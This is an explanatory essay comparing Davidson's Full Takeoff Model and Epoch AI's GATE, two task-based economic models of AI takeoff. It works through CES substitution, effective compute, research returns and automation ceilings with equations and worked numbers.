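# Task-based production in two models of AI takeoff: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE

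## Tasks, substitution and effective compute

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a small part of the work that people now do to doing nearly all of it. Its length affects how much warning people would get and how much change weaker systems would bring before the strongest ones arrived. That length is hard to estimate because the process reinforces itself. AI that does more work raises output and speeds up research. The extra output pays for more computers, and the research lets each computer do more. Developers can then use the added computation to train AI that does still more work.

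The Full Takeoff Model (FTM), from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), and Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) are simulation models that put this loop into equations. Both take from growth economics the idea that production consists of many tasks, and from AI forecasting the idea that the amount of computation, adjusted for software improvements, determines which tasks AI can do.

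### Production as a set of tasks

A textbook production function turns quantities of capital and labour into output. It handles automation badly because it has no way to represent a machine taking over a task that a person used to do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) mention a related old puzzle about whether a better computer counts as more capital, as if the firm owned twice as many old ones, or as more labour, as if the user had more hours in the day.

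The task approach avoids the puzzle by dividing production into separate tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed. People can do all of the tasks and machines can do some, and automating a task means switching it from people to machines. Within a task, people and machines are simple substitutes. They are usually complements when they do different tasks, because a farm grows nothing if nobody plants the seed, however well the soil is tilled.

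Jones and Tonetti trace the task-based approach from Zeira (1998) through the work of Acemoglu and Restrepo to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), who used it to study AI as the latest form of automation. In their model, the productivity of capital and labour at each task stays constant, and the automated share of tasks rises along a path set by the modeller. Tasks that remain with people can hold growth back for a long time, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes an earlier version by Robin Hanson (2001), in which machines first take the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. Growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which he put at 40%. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to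 AGI*, ordered tasks by computational complexity, with capital able to do those below a threshold and only labour able to do those above it, an approach that both takeoff models use.

Davidson could describe software research today, where the input is human researchers, and software research after full automation, where the input is computation. He adopted the task-based approach to model the transition between the two, which it represents as a fraction *f*, the share of tasks automated, rising continuously from 0 to 1. He had reviewed most mainstream growth models in earlier work and found nothing more promising. He also liked that the approach can attribute a good part of the last 150 years of growth to automation, so that AI continues a process economists have already seen.

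Both models use a fixed list of tasks, while real economies invent new work. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by arguing that most work that seems new is a new way of doing an old task. People tilled by hand, for example, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Davidson suggests that the growing weight of unautomated tasks in his model can stand in for new ones. Epoch AI lists the fixed set of tasks in *GATE* as a limitation. None of this adds new tasks to either model, so if AI creates a lot of new work that only people can do, both will overstate how much of the economy a given AI system has automated.

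### How easily one input replaces another

How much the remaining human tasks hold output back depends on how well plenty of one input makes up for scarcity of another. Both models express this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For inputs $X_i$ with weights $a_i$ that sum to one,

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i X_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1.$$

The substitution parameter ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ. If buyers pay each input its marginal product, the relative price of two inputs is

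$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{a_1}{a_2}\left(\frac{X_1}{X_2}\right)^{\rho-1}.$$

Turn this round and the relative quantity varies with the relative price to the power −1/(1−ρ). When one input becomes 1% dearer relative to the other, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other, with

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

As ρ approaches zero, $X_i^{\rho}$ is close to $1+\rho\ln X_i$, so the logarithm of output approaches the weighted average of the logarithms of the inputs. This gives the Cobb-Douglas function, $Y=\prod_i X_i^{a_i}$, in which σ equals 1 and any input can substitute for any other, but at a worsening rate. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the smallest input dominates the sum and output approaches $\min_i X_i$, so the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

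An example with two equally weighted inputs gives a feel for the range. Hold the first at 1 and raise the second.

| ρ | σ | Output with second input at 100 | Output as second input grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 50.5 | no limit |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| minus infinity (fixed proportions) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

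When one input is fixed, adding enough of the other can raise output to any level if the substitution parameter is zero or higher, but only up to a limit if the parameter is negative.

A single CES function has an awkward property: it imposes the same σ on every pair of inputs. Nesting gets round this by feeding the result of one aggregation into another. Suppose two tasks combine into a task composite *T*, which then joins capital *K*:

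$$T = \left(\tfrac12 X_1^{\rho} + \tfrac12 X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Y = K^{1/2}\,T^{1/2}.$$

With ρ = −0.5, one unit of the first task and 100 of the second, *T* is 3.3, as in the table. With one unit of capital, output is the square root of *T*, about 1.8. The scarce task limits *T* severely, but *T* and capital substitute for each other more easily than the two tasks do. If both tasks grew without limit, so would output, even with capital fixed. If the outer level also had a ρ of −0.5, output could not rise above four times its starting value. So a model's long-run behaviour can depend on the outer level, even when its builder has chosen the inner one carefully.

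GATE has the first of these shapes, with CES tasks inside a Cobb-Douglas function and a third factor, such as land, beside capital. (Epoch AI also writes *T* for the computation that full automation requires, which is an unrelated quantity.)

### The ceiling under partial automation

Now take a continuum of equally important tasks, with total measure one, and combine them with a CES function. AI can do a share *f* of them. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one person would. Spread *N* digital workers evenly over the automated tasks, so that each gets *N/f*, and *L* people evenly over the rest, so that each gets *L*/(1−*f*). Adding up,

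$$T = \left( f\left(\frac{N}{f}\right)^{\rho} + (1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho} = \left( f^{1-\rho}N^{\rho} + (1-f)^{1-\rho}L^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Before any automation, *f* is zero and *T* equals *L*. (The formula presumes enough digital workers that nobody wants to keep people on automated tasks, which holds once *N/f* is at least *L*/(1−*f*).)

If ρ is negative, $N^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and the whole first term disappears. What remains is

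$$T \to (1-f)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}\,L.$$

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is −3. Automating half of all tasks can therefore multiply the composite by at most 8, and automating 90% of them by at most 1,000, even with unlimited AI labour. The approach to the ceiling is slow, particularly at the higher automated share:

| Digital workers per person | T relative to start, f = 0.5 | T relative to start, f = 0.9 |
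|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 620 |
| without limit | 8 | 1,000 |

These figures are multiples of the composite. If capital stays fixed and *T* enters output with an exponent of one half, as in the nesting example, the ceilings on output are their square roots, roughly 2.8 and 32.

The ceiling is the product of two effects. First, AI removes the automated tasks as constraints, which at ρ = −0.5 multiplies output by 4 when *f* is 0.5 and by 100 when *f* is 0.9. Second, labour reallocates from those tasks to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1−*f*), or 2 and 10 in the same two cases. Jones and Tonetti's slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), give the first effect alone as $(1/(1-s))^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, where *s* is the share of spending that goes to the perfectly automated tasks. The ceiling formula reduces to this one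 when the reallocation factor is removed and *s* equals *f*. Even under fixed proportions the second effect remains, so doubling the number of people on each remaining task still doubles output.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the substitution parameter. At ρ = −1, Jones and Tonetti's baseline, it drops to 4 when half the tasks are automated and 100 when 90% are. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. The last few tasks also have a large effect. At ρ = −0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling from a thousand to a million, and at 100% there is none, because the composite is then just *N*. Two forecasters who agree about everything else can therefore predict very different end points if one doubts that AI will ever do the last 1% of tasks and the other expects it to do them all.

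### Why automated tasks become cheap

With equal weights, the price formula above implies that task *i* receives the fraction $(X_i/T)^{\rho}$ of all spending on tasks. When ρ is negative, this fraction falls if output of the task grows faster than the composite, because the quantity rises but the price falls by more. In the example with half of tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, the automated half receives 50% of spending when there is one digital worker per person, 9% when there are a hundred and 1% when there are ten thousand.

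Economists call this pattern the Baumol effect. Activities whose productivity rises fast, such as agriculture, become cheaper and shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity rises slowly, such as health care and education, take up a growing share. These examples are Davidson's. Jones and Tonetti add computing. Although computers are used everywhere, their share of income has fallen because the drop in their prices outweighed the growth in their use, which is consistent with a σ below one.

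Each newly automated task has the opposite effect, moving some spending from people to machines. Whether the machines' total share rises or falls depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast machines improve at tasks they already do, so a stable labour share is poor evidence that little automation is happening. For the same reason, current spending is an unreliable measure of *f*. Davidson instead weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so a task still counts towards the percentage after AI has made it nearly free.

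### Effective compute, and where digital workers come from

So far *f* and *N* have been taken as given, but both models derive them from effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Physical computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. If researchers find an algorithm that gets the same performance from half as many operations, every existing chip provides twice as much effective compute.

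Davidson measures it in 2020-FLOP: the number of operations that would have been necessary with the algorithms of 2020. For a training run he multiplies three numbers,

$$\text{2020-FLOP} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{2020-FLOP per FLOP}.$$

Effective compute is the product of three terms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In Davidson's illustration, the terms grow at continuous rates of 30%, 40% and 40% a year, so effective compute grows at 110% a year and increases a millionfold in about 13 years. *GATE* measures effective compute in eFLOP and sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of the simulation. The studies it cites find that the computation needed for a given benchmark result halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Software improvements apply immediately to every chip in service, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

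Measuring AI progress with a single number, effective compute, leaves out data and treats an algorithmic advance as equally useful at every scale. Davidson notes that an advance might also reduce the compute needed to train a system without reducing the compute needed to run it.

That last distinction is important for both models. Training is the computation that produces a model's parameters. Developers pay for it once, and afterwards anyone with the parameters can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Running the model costs computation every time. Training therefore settles which tasks AI can do: each has a training requirement, and *f* is the share of tasks whose requirement the largest run so far has met. Runtime computation settles how much of them AI does:

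$$N_i = \frac{\text{runtime compute devoted to task } i}{\text{compute needed to match one person at task } i}.$$

The separation is not complete, because a smaller model that runs for longer on a task can sometimes match a larger one. GATE includes this trade-off, within bounds.

One of Davidson's rough calculations connects the two. Suppose developers train an AI able to do every cognitive task with $10^{32}$ 2020-FLOP over four months. Four months is about ten million seconds, so their hardware performs $10^{25}$ effective operations a second. If they then use a tenth of it to run the new system, and matching one person takes $10^{16}$ operations a second, they have 100 million digital workers. An organisation with enough compute to train such a system can therefore, almost automatically, run a huge number of copies. In the composite, *f* is usually the binding constraint and *N* follows.

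### Research that gets harder

Hardware and software efficiency improve through research, and both models use a standard law from growth economics for how fast. In GATE's notation, with *H* for efficiency and *I* for the research input,

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta\, H^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The parameter θ sets the scale, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time make each other less productive. When φ is positive, the term $H^{-\phi}$ means that the same research effort yields smaller percentage gains as efficiency rises, so a constant growth rate requires ever more research.

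Davidson states the law as a rule of thumb that each doubling of cumulative research input doubles efficiency *r* times. When λ = 1, the equation above integrates to this rule, with *r* = 1/φ. (His footnote gives *r* = 1/(1−φ) because he follows an older convention, in which φ is one minus GATE's φ.) His central values of *r* are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, so each doubling of hardware efficiency takes about 1.14 times as much research as the one before, and each doubling of software efficiency about 1.74 times as much.

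The software figure is uncertain. Davidson divided the growth in efficiency of image-recognition algorithms, 52% a year, by a 20% growth rate for research input, which gives about 2.5. He then halved the result because progress on a popular benchmark is probably faster than progress towards general AI, and his simulations allowed anything from 0.8 to 5. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu quote a much lower estimate of λ/φ, about 0.32, so research on chips and algorithms has so far had unusually high returns. In both models, the returns decline as efficiency nears its physical limits.

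The models differ in what *I* consists of. Davidson's model builds it from tasks, with separate sets for hardware and software research, and uses a third set for goods production. GATE has one set of tasks, in goods production, and funds research from total output.

### Who built the models, and why

Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, after Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch had coded it. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines the automation model of Aghion, Jones and Jones with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estim
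ates the computation needed to train human-level AI from comparisons with living brains. Davidson asked how long the world would have between partial and total automation. He measures this as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025. Epoch says Davidson's work inspired the model's automation process, but GATE has a broader economic purpose, which is to show how output, consumption, investment and automation would develop under assumptions the user can vary. An imagined planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital to get the best stream of consumption over time. Davidson instead sets such spending paths himself. For example, he guesses that hardware research budgets would grow by about 17% a year once investors "wake up" to what AI can do.

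## Davidson's model gives goods, hardware research and software research their own tasks

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency. The general economy produces the chips and the money to buy them, hardware researchers design chips that do more computation for the same price, and software researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations. To find out how automation would change the growth of each term, Davidson gave goods, hardware research and software research separate production functions with the same task-based form but different inputs and weights.

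In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each function takes capital, human labour, effective compute, a level of automation and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output not explained by the quantities of the inputs. The simulation runs in timesteps, and the outputs of each step determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next. Labour and TFP follow paths set outside the model.

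Goods production yields gross world product, *Y*. Some of it becomes new capital and some of it buys computers. Let *s* be the share of world product spent on computers, *h* hardware efficiency in FLOP per dollar, and *F* the number of operations that the world's AI chips could perform in a year. Then

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + s_t\,Y_t\,h_t.$$

Hardware research raises *h*, and software research raises software efficiency, *q*. Effective compute is *qF*. A share of the compute goes to the largest training run, which determines which further tasks AI can do, and the rest can run AI in any of the three sectors. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, trace the resulting feedback through higher investment, cheaper compute and better algorithms.

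Davidson groups chip manufacturing with goods instead of giving it its own production function. He assumes that if AI raises the growth of world product from 3% to 5%, growth in chip spending also rises by two points, for example from 22% to 24% a year. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls this conservative, because demand for chips is so high that firms would probably use AI in chip factories before most other places. He does allow AI to be concentrated in research. Once investors "wake up", the share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers rises quickly, to about 10% in the report. The published summary, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), puts the cap at about 20%.

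The model also separates goods production from hardware research more sharply than a real factory does. Davidson attributes all growth in spending on computation to more chips and all growth in FLOP per dollar to better chips, which assumes that the price of a chip stays constant. But a new plant that makes smaller transistors produces both more chips and better ones. Davidson suspects that his split attributes too much of past growth to more chips, but guesses that correcting it would change the results little.

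### The Cobb-Douglas version

Davidson explains the structure with Cobb-Douglas functions, which are easier to work with on paper than the ones in the simulation. Software research is the simplest case. If $L_S$ is the number of software workers and $C_S$ the AI labour that the sector's compute can supply, research input is

$$I_S = L_S^{\,1-f}\,C_S^{\,f}.$$

To see where this comes from, suppose total input is the geometric mean of the inputs to many equally important tasks. With people and AI each spread evenly over their own tasks, as before,

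$$I_S = \left(\frac{L_S}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}\left(\frac{C_S}{f}\right)^{f} = \frac{L_S^{\,1-f}\,C_S^{\,f}}{f^{\,f}(1-f)^{1-f}}.$$

Davidson drops the denominator as unimportant. Dividing by it would multiply the result by a factor that ranges from 1, when none or all of the tasks are automated, to 2, when half are. That factor is small compared with the compute stock, which grows by orders of magnitude.

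Davidson describes $C_S$ as a quantity of 2020-FLOP, but if *f* is changing, the formula makes sense only if $C_S$ counts digital workers. With FLOP, measuring compute in units a thousand times smaller would multiply research input by $1000^f$, so the choice of unit would change automation's apparent effect.

With *f* held fixed, the growth rate of research input is a weighted average,

$$g(I_S) = (1-f)\,g(L_S) + f\,g(C_S),$$

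and Davidson uses this to judge when AI begins to matter more than rising human investment. While automation is under way, the full derivative has another term, equal to the speed at which *f* rises times the logarithm of the ratio between AI input per automated task and human input per remaining task. This can be large. With half of tasks automated, 100 digital workers per person and *f* rising by ten percentage points a year, it adds 46 points to the growth rate. The weighted average therefore understates how much a rapid burst of automation speeds up research, at least in the Cobb-Douglas version.

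Hardware research and goods production also use capital. If α is the share of tasks that capital performs, the equations become

$$I_H = K_H^{\,0.3}\,L_H^{\,0.7(1-f)}\,C_H^{\,0.7f}, \qquad Y = K_G^{\,0.5}\,L_G^{\,0.5(1-f)}\,C_G^{\,0.5f},$$

with α at 0.3 for hardware and 0.5 for goods. For software it is zero. AI can take over the human part of each function but not the capital part, so α limits what automation can do. Suppose AI has automated every cognitive task and there are 100 digital workers for each person who used to do the work. If capital stays fixed, software research input rises a hundredfold, hardware research input 25-fold and goods output tenfold.

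Davidson includes capital in hardware research because engineers have to test materials and new chip designs on physical equipment. His figure of 30% for capital's share is less certain. In the data he consulted, which cover research in general rather than chip research, labour receives 65% of spending, or as much as 90% if some categories count as labour. Capital's share could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 35%, and his figure is near the top of that range. With a 10% share, the 25-fold rise in the example would be 63-fold.

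For goods, he starts from the share of income that goes to labour, about 65% in rich countries and 50% worldwide. Some of this pays for physical work, which AI without a body cannot do. He nevertheless assigns the full 50% to cognitive work, and argues that manual jobs have a large cognitive component. A plumber's distinctive skill, for instance, is mostly in working out what to change and how, and only a little in the movements themselves. He concedes that 50% is too high for the world economy and defends it on the ground that he cares more about the semiconductor industry, which determines how much compute the world has. But the same function also generates his figures for world product, and there the concession matters. With a cognitive share of 40%, the tenfold rise in goods output would be 6.3-fold. (He suggests looking at wages job by job to see how much of each job someone could do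 remotely, which would give a better estimate.)

None of these equations has a separate term for physical labour. Either capital does a task throughout, or people do it until AI takes over. Davidson advises counting tasks that need physical labour among capital's tasks, which is reasonable as long as robots stay rare. If AI soon designed cheap, capable robots, AI would start to take over tasks that the model reserves for capital.

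### The CES version

The simulation replaces the Cobb-Douglas functions with CES ones, because otherwise enough AI labour on the automated tasks could make up for any shortage elsewhere. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the online version, where visitors can change the parameters.

The model aggregates inputs at two levels. Within cognitive work, it combines the people and AI in each sector *j* into a task composite $T_j$, using the CES formula from the previous section with that sector's own $f_j$, $L_j$ and $C_j$ (in place of *N*).

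Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, the value used in the earlier examples. He calculates that automating 20% of tasks multiplies the composite by 1.25 if AI only matches people's former output on those tasks, and by about 2 if AI labour is unlimited. For 75% of tasks, the multipliers are 4 and 64. He presents this as a calculation about GDP in a simplified economy without capital, then applies the same logic to research. He does not give separate values of ρ for hardware and software tasks alongside the calculation.

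With 100 digital workers per person, the two versions compare as follows. (The Cobb-Douglas column includes the factor that Davidson drops.)

| Share of tasks automated | Cognitive input relative to start, Cobb-Douglas | Cognitive input relative to start, CES with ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 6.6 |
| 75% | 55 | 28 |
| 90% | 87 | 73 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The versions give the same result once AI can do every task and differ most at intermediate levels of automation. For a given stock of AI labour, the CES version therefore mainly delays the effects of automation. Automating 25% or 50% of tasks has a smaller effect, and more of the total gain comes from the last few tasks.

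At the outer level, cognitive work combines with capital. Measuring both relative to their starting amounts, the function for goods is

$$Y = A\left(\alpha\,K_G^{\,\rho_K} + (1-\alpha)\,T_G^{\,\rho_K}\right)^{1/\rho_K},$$

where *A* is TFP and $\rho_K$ is the substitution parameter between capital and cognitive work. Hardware research has the same shape. There Davidson also raises labour and capital to the power λ before combining them, to allow for duplicated effort, and his best guess for λ is roughly two-thirds.

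Davidson's summary expresses $\rho_K$ through ceilings and not as a number. If AI automated all cognitive tasks and there were unlimited AI labour but no extra capital, his "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. The formula turns these into parameter values. As *T* grows without limit, output approaches $\alpha^{1/\rho_K}$ times its starting level, so with capital shares of 0.5 and 0.3 the ceilings imply a $\rho_K$ of about −0.39 for goods and −0.26 for hardware research. Since the ceilings are round numbers, the defaults behind them could easily be −0.4 and −0.25, which would give 5.7 and 123. (The *Takeoff speeds report* has a ceiling of about four for GDP, which corresponds to −0.5, so Davidson seems to have loosened this limit between drafts.)

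The ceilings are also why the model needs two levels. If all tasks, including capital's, were combined in a single CES function with ρ at −0.5, unlimited AI could raise hardware research input only 11-fold. A hundredfold increase is possible only if capital and cognitive work substitute for each other more easily than cognitive tasks do among themselves.

Putting the inferred values into the formula, with every cognitive task automated, capital fixed and λ at 1, gives

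| Sector | Capital's initial share | Rise with 100 digital workers per person, Cobb-Douglas | The same, CES | Rise with unlimited digital workers, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research, ignoring experiments | 0% | 100 | 100 | no limit |
| Hardware research | 30% | 25 | 13 | 100 |
| Goods | 50% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In the CES version, α is capital's share of income only at the start. In the goods example with 100 digital workers per person, that share would end up at about 86%, because capital would then be the scarce input.

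### Experiments in software research

The zero share for capital looks odd because AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and a large experiment can occupy thousands of chips. Davidson's documents contain conflicting statements about whether the model accounts for this.

Davidson notes beside the equation for software research in the *Takeoff speeds report* that physical compute performs a constant fraction of software tasks in the FTM, and that he omits this for simplicity. But he writes in a footnote a few pages earlier that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments, and in an appendix that capital enters the function for hardware research but not the one for software. His published summary matches the note beside the equation. In the summary, he writes that physical compute for experiments plays the role in software research that capital plays in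 the other sectors, and that a shortage of it could slow progress.

The footnote and the appendix most likely describe an earlier simulation. The report still has unfinished passages marked "TODO" and refers readers to an "old spreadsheet version" of the model as well as to Epoch's code, while the summary accompanied the finished release. If so, the published FTM includes experiments, but the Cobb-Douglas equation and the earlier simulation do not. According to the same footnote, software efficiency almost always doubles in under six months by the time AI can do every cognitive task. That result comes from the simulation without experiments, so it may not hold in the published model.

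The distinction between physical and effective compute is what makes experiments a constraint. Better software increases the number of digital workers that a chip can run. In the FTM it does not increase the physical operations available for experiments. To see the effect, give experiments a share β of software research and use the simpler Cobb-Douglas form. With all cognitive tasks automated and a fixed fraction of compute going to each use, research input is proportional to

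$$F^{\beta}\,(qF)^{1-\beta} = F\,q^{1-\beta}.$$

If β were 0.3, doubling software efficiency would raise research input by a factor of 1.6, while doubling the stock of chips would still double it. With a negative $\rho_K$ the limit is stricter, and beyond some point better software doesn't help until there are more or better chips. Davidson's summary gives ceilings for goods and hardware research but none for software research in the same passage, so the value of $\rho_K$ for software research is unknown here. This gap is unfortunate because AI progress feeds back into further AI progress fastest in software.

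Davidson separately assumes that effective compute performs a small percentage of software tasks from the start, to represent developers' use of calculators and spreadsheets. This gives *f* a starting value slightly above zero, which he says makes no material difference.

### Two levels of automation

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has three production functions but only two levels of automation, one for goods and services and one that hardware and software research share. A single training run determines both levels. They differ partly because Davidson weights tasks in the economy by 2020 earnings and tasks in R&D by their share of research. An AI that could write and test code but do little else would cover a much larger part of software research than of the economy.

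He also sets the training requirements for research tasks slightly lower. In his example, by the time AI can readily automate 20% of the tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of those in research. Research then speeds up before the economy shows much sign of automation. Allowing for this shortens his median takeoff time by about a year. He thinks the technological, social and regulatory barriers to automation are higher for goods and services than for research. That is plausible, but he has no measurements of the gap in training requirements.

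AI has another advantage in research. Separately from the compute needed to match a person, Davidson credits AI with one-time productivity gains: a factor of 3 because it needs no sleep or leisure, 2 for better motivation and, in research only, 10 for thinking faster. Together these multiply productivity by 60 in research and 6 in goods production. He derives the factor of 10 from a possible thousandfold speed-up over people. With λ at two-thirds, having a thousandth as many researchers do the same amount of thinking avoids enough duplicated work to make that thinking ten times as productive. Research could therefore get ten times as much effective labour as goods production from the same compute, before counting any difference in *f*.

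To automate a task fully, AI also has to replace everyone who does it, and research employs few people. Davidson's starting figures are 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in hardware research. He calculated them by multiplying world population by the share of world product spent on each field. He admits that both are 10 to 100 times too high, because researchers earn far more than the average worker. The error has little effect, since the size of the largest training run is nearly always what delays automation in these sectors.

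### Cognitive output

World product is a poor measure of what AI can do in this model. Once capital is the scarce input, a tenfold increase in the number of AIs might raise output by much less than a factor of two, although the AIs could still outthink and outplan everyone else. Davidson therefore also tracks cognitive output, meaning the output of the tasks that capital does not perform. In the Cobb-Douglas version it is

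$$\text{cognitive output} = L_G^{\,1-f}\,C_G^{\,f},$$

and the corresponding quantity in the CES version is the task composite $T_G$.

Davidson measures cognitive output in remote human workers. If people and AI together make as much progress on a piece of software in a month as 1,000 remote workers would have made without AI, their cognitive output is 1,000. Davidson counts people and AI together because he sees no good way to divide the credit. For example, if output were the number of people times the number of AIs, removing either group would reduce it to zero, so all of the output could be credited to either one.

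Davidson calculates the ratio of cognitive output to what people alone would have produced, counting AI from before 2020 as one of their ordinary tools. One of his measures of takeoff is the time this ratio takes to rise from 2 to 10. With 100 digital workers per person and ρ at −0.5, the ratio would reach 2 when AI had automated about 21% of tasks and 10 when it had automated about 58%. A large majority of people could still be working when the ratio reached 10.

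Davidson trusts forecasts of cognitive output more than forecasts of world product, which need extra assumptions about equipment, regulation and the effort of fitting AI into existing firms. But nobody can measure cognitive output directly, and he acknowledges a risk that such quantities exist only in the growth model. His measure also comes from the goods sector. AI automates research earlier than goods production and gets a larger productivity bonus in research, so the research labour available for improving AI can grow much faster than the measure suggests.

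### Research in other fields

The FTM leaves out AI's effect on research outside hardware and software. In the model, AI can help build houses and write reports, but it cannot invent a new building material. TFP in goods production therefore grows along a preset path, regardless of how many AIs there are. Adding this kind of research would make takeoff faster. Davidson thinks the difference would be modest, at least initially, because AI raises output sooner by doing existing work than by discovering better ways to do it.

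He gives two reasons. First, doubling all the inputs to production doubles output, whereas doubling research raises productivity by much less. Second, the benefits of research depend on cumulative research effort, which takes years to double. If research effort had been growing at 4% a year for a long time and then doubled overnight, the cumulative total would still take ten years to double, compared with 17 without the jump.

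The comparison of sizes is less convincing, because AI increases cognitive input but not capital. In the Cobb-Douglas version, doubling cognitive input with capital fixed raises output by 41%. Davidson cites an economy-wide *r* of about one-third, at which doubling cumulative research raises productivity by 26%. The gap is much narrower than his wording suggests, so the case for leaving out general research rests mostly on the delay. He also mentions two reasons to include it, that people eventually want new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones and that research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

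The omission matters most late in the process. With capital fixed, unlimited AI labour in goods production can raise output about sixfold in his central case. A thousandfold increase in cumulative research would raise productivity tenfold at the same *r*, without any extra capital in goods production. The omission probably has little effect on the time from 20% to 100% automation, because progress over that period depends mainly on chips and algorithms, which have their own research sectors. It has a much larger effect on the model's figures for world product after full automation, which it likely biases downward.

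## GATE has one set of tasks and pays for research out of output

In GATE, the world economy spends part of its output on hardware and software research, just as it does on consumption goods, ordinary capital and AI chips. Neither kind of research has its own workforce, compute or share of tasks automated.

### Goods production

Epoch lines up all labour tasks between 0 and 1, from the easiest for AI to the hardest. People can do every task, and AI can do those up to *f*. If $L_i$ people and $N_i$ digital workers do task *i*, the amount they do is

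$$T_i=\begin{cases}L_i+N_i & \text{if } i\le f\\ L_i & \text{if } i>f.\end{cases}$$

A CES function combines the tasks into the task composite,

$$T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho<0,$$

and a Cobb-Douglas function turns the composite and two other inputs into gross world product:

$$Y=A\,T^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}.$$

*K* is ordinary physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, *F* is a factor in fixed supply, such as land, and *A* is total factor productivity. AI chips contribute to output through the digital workers that run on them and are not part of *K*.

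GATE's tasks include all economically useful work, physical as well as cognitive, so they cover more than Davidson's, and full automation in GATE includes manual work such as plumbing. Capital's exponent α therefore covers less than it does in the FTM, where it also includes physical labour. GATE does not model robots separately, and Epoch AI concedes that the difference between cognitive and manual tasks is probably important, since AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world.

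Epoch allows only negative values of ρ, from −5 to −0.2, because it wants unautomated tasks to act as bottlenecks. The default is −0.65 (σ ≈ 0.61). If people can move to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise the composite at most 5.8-fold when AI does half of all tasks and about 350-fold when it does 90%. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, these limits are 8-fold and 1,000-fold.

The evidence for this default is thin. Epoch AI takes it from a meta-analysis by Knoblach and colleagues (2019), who put the long-run elasticity of substitution for the aggregate economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch converts both ends of that range to ρ and averages them, which gives −0.69, though Epoch reports roughly −0.65. Averaging the elasticities first would have given −0.52, almost Davidson's figure. The range is also very wide for this purpose, since the ceiling at 90% automation is 66 at the low end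 and 49 million at the high end.

A bigger problem is that GATE uses Knoblach and colleagues' result for substitution between labour tasks, when they studied substitution between capital and labour. For capital and labour, GATE's Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of 1, which is above the range Knoblach and colleagues found.

Epoch sets α at 0.35, based loosely on estimates of capital's share of income that mostly lie near that value but run from 0.2 to 0.6. The default for μ is zero, so the fixed factor plays no part unless a user gives it one. The default production function is therefore

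$$Y=A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}.$$

(It is a coincidence that 0.65 appears both here and in ρ.) To illustrate ρ, Epoch AI says that at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of tasks would multiply total output by 2.25 if nobody moved to other tasks. That figure is correct for the composite, but world product would be multiplied by only 1.7 because capital stays fixed.

With μ at zero, doubling *T* and *K* together doubles output. Once AI can do every task, people can buy more of both, since more chips mean more digital workers, and growth is no longer limited by the human population. Economists call this AK growth, after the simplest model in which output is proportional to a stock that investment can expand. A positive μ weakens this growth, and at 0.1, doubling both inputs multiplies output by only 1.87.

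GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated. Epoch AI chose this figure so that the share of world product spent on running AI at the start of the model would match the real share. That share is small, and a tenth of all tasks can account for so little spending only if machines do them in very large quantities. If computing takes 0.1% of world product, the default ρ implies that output of each automated task is about 600 times the composite.

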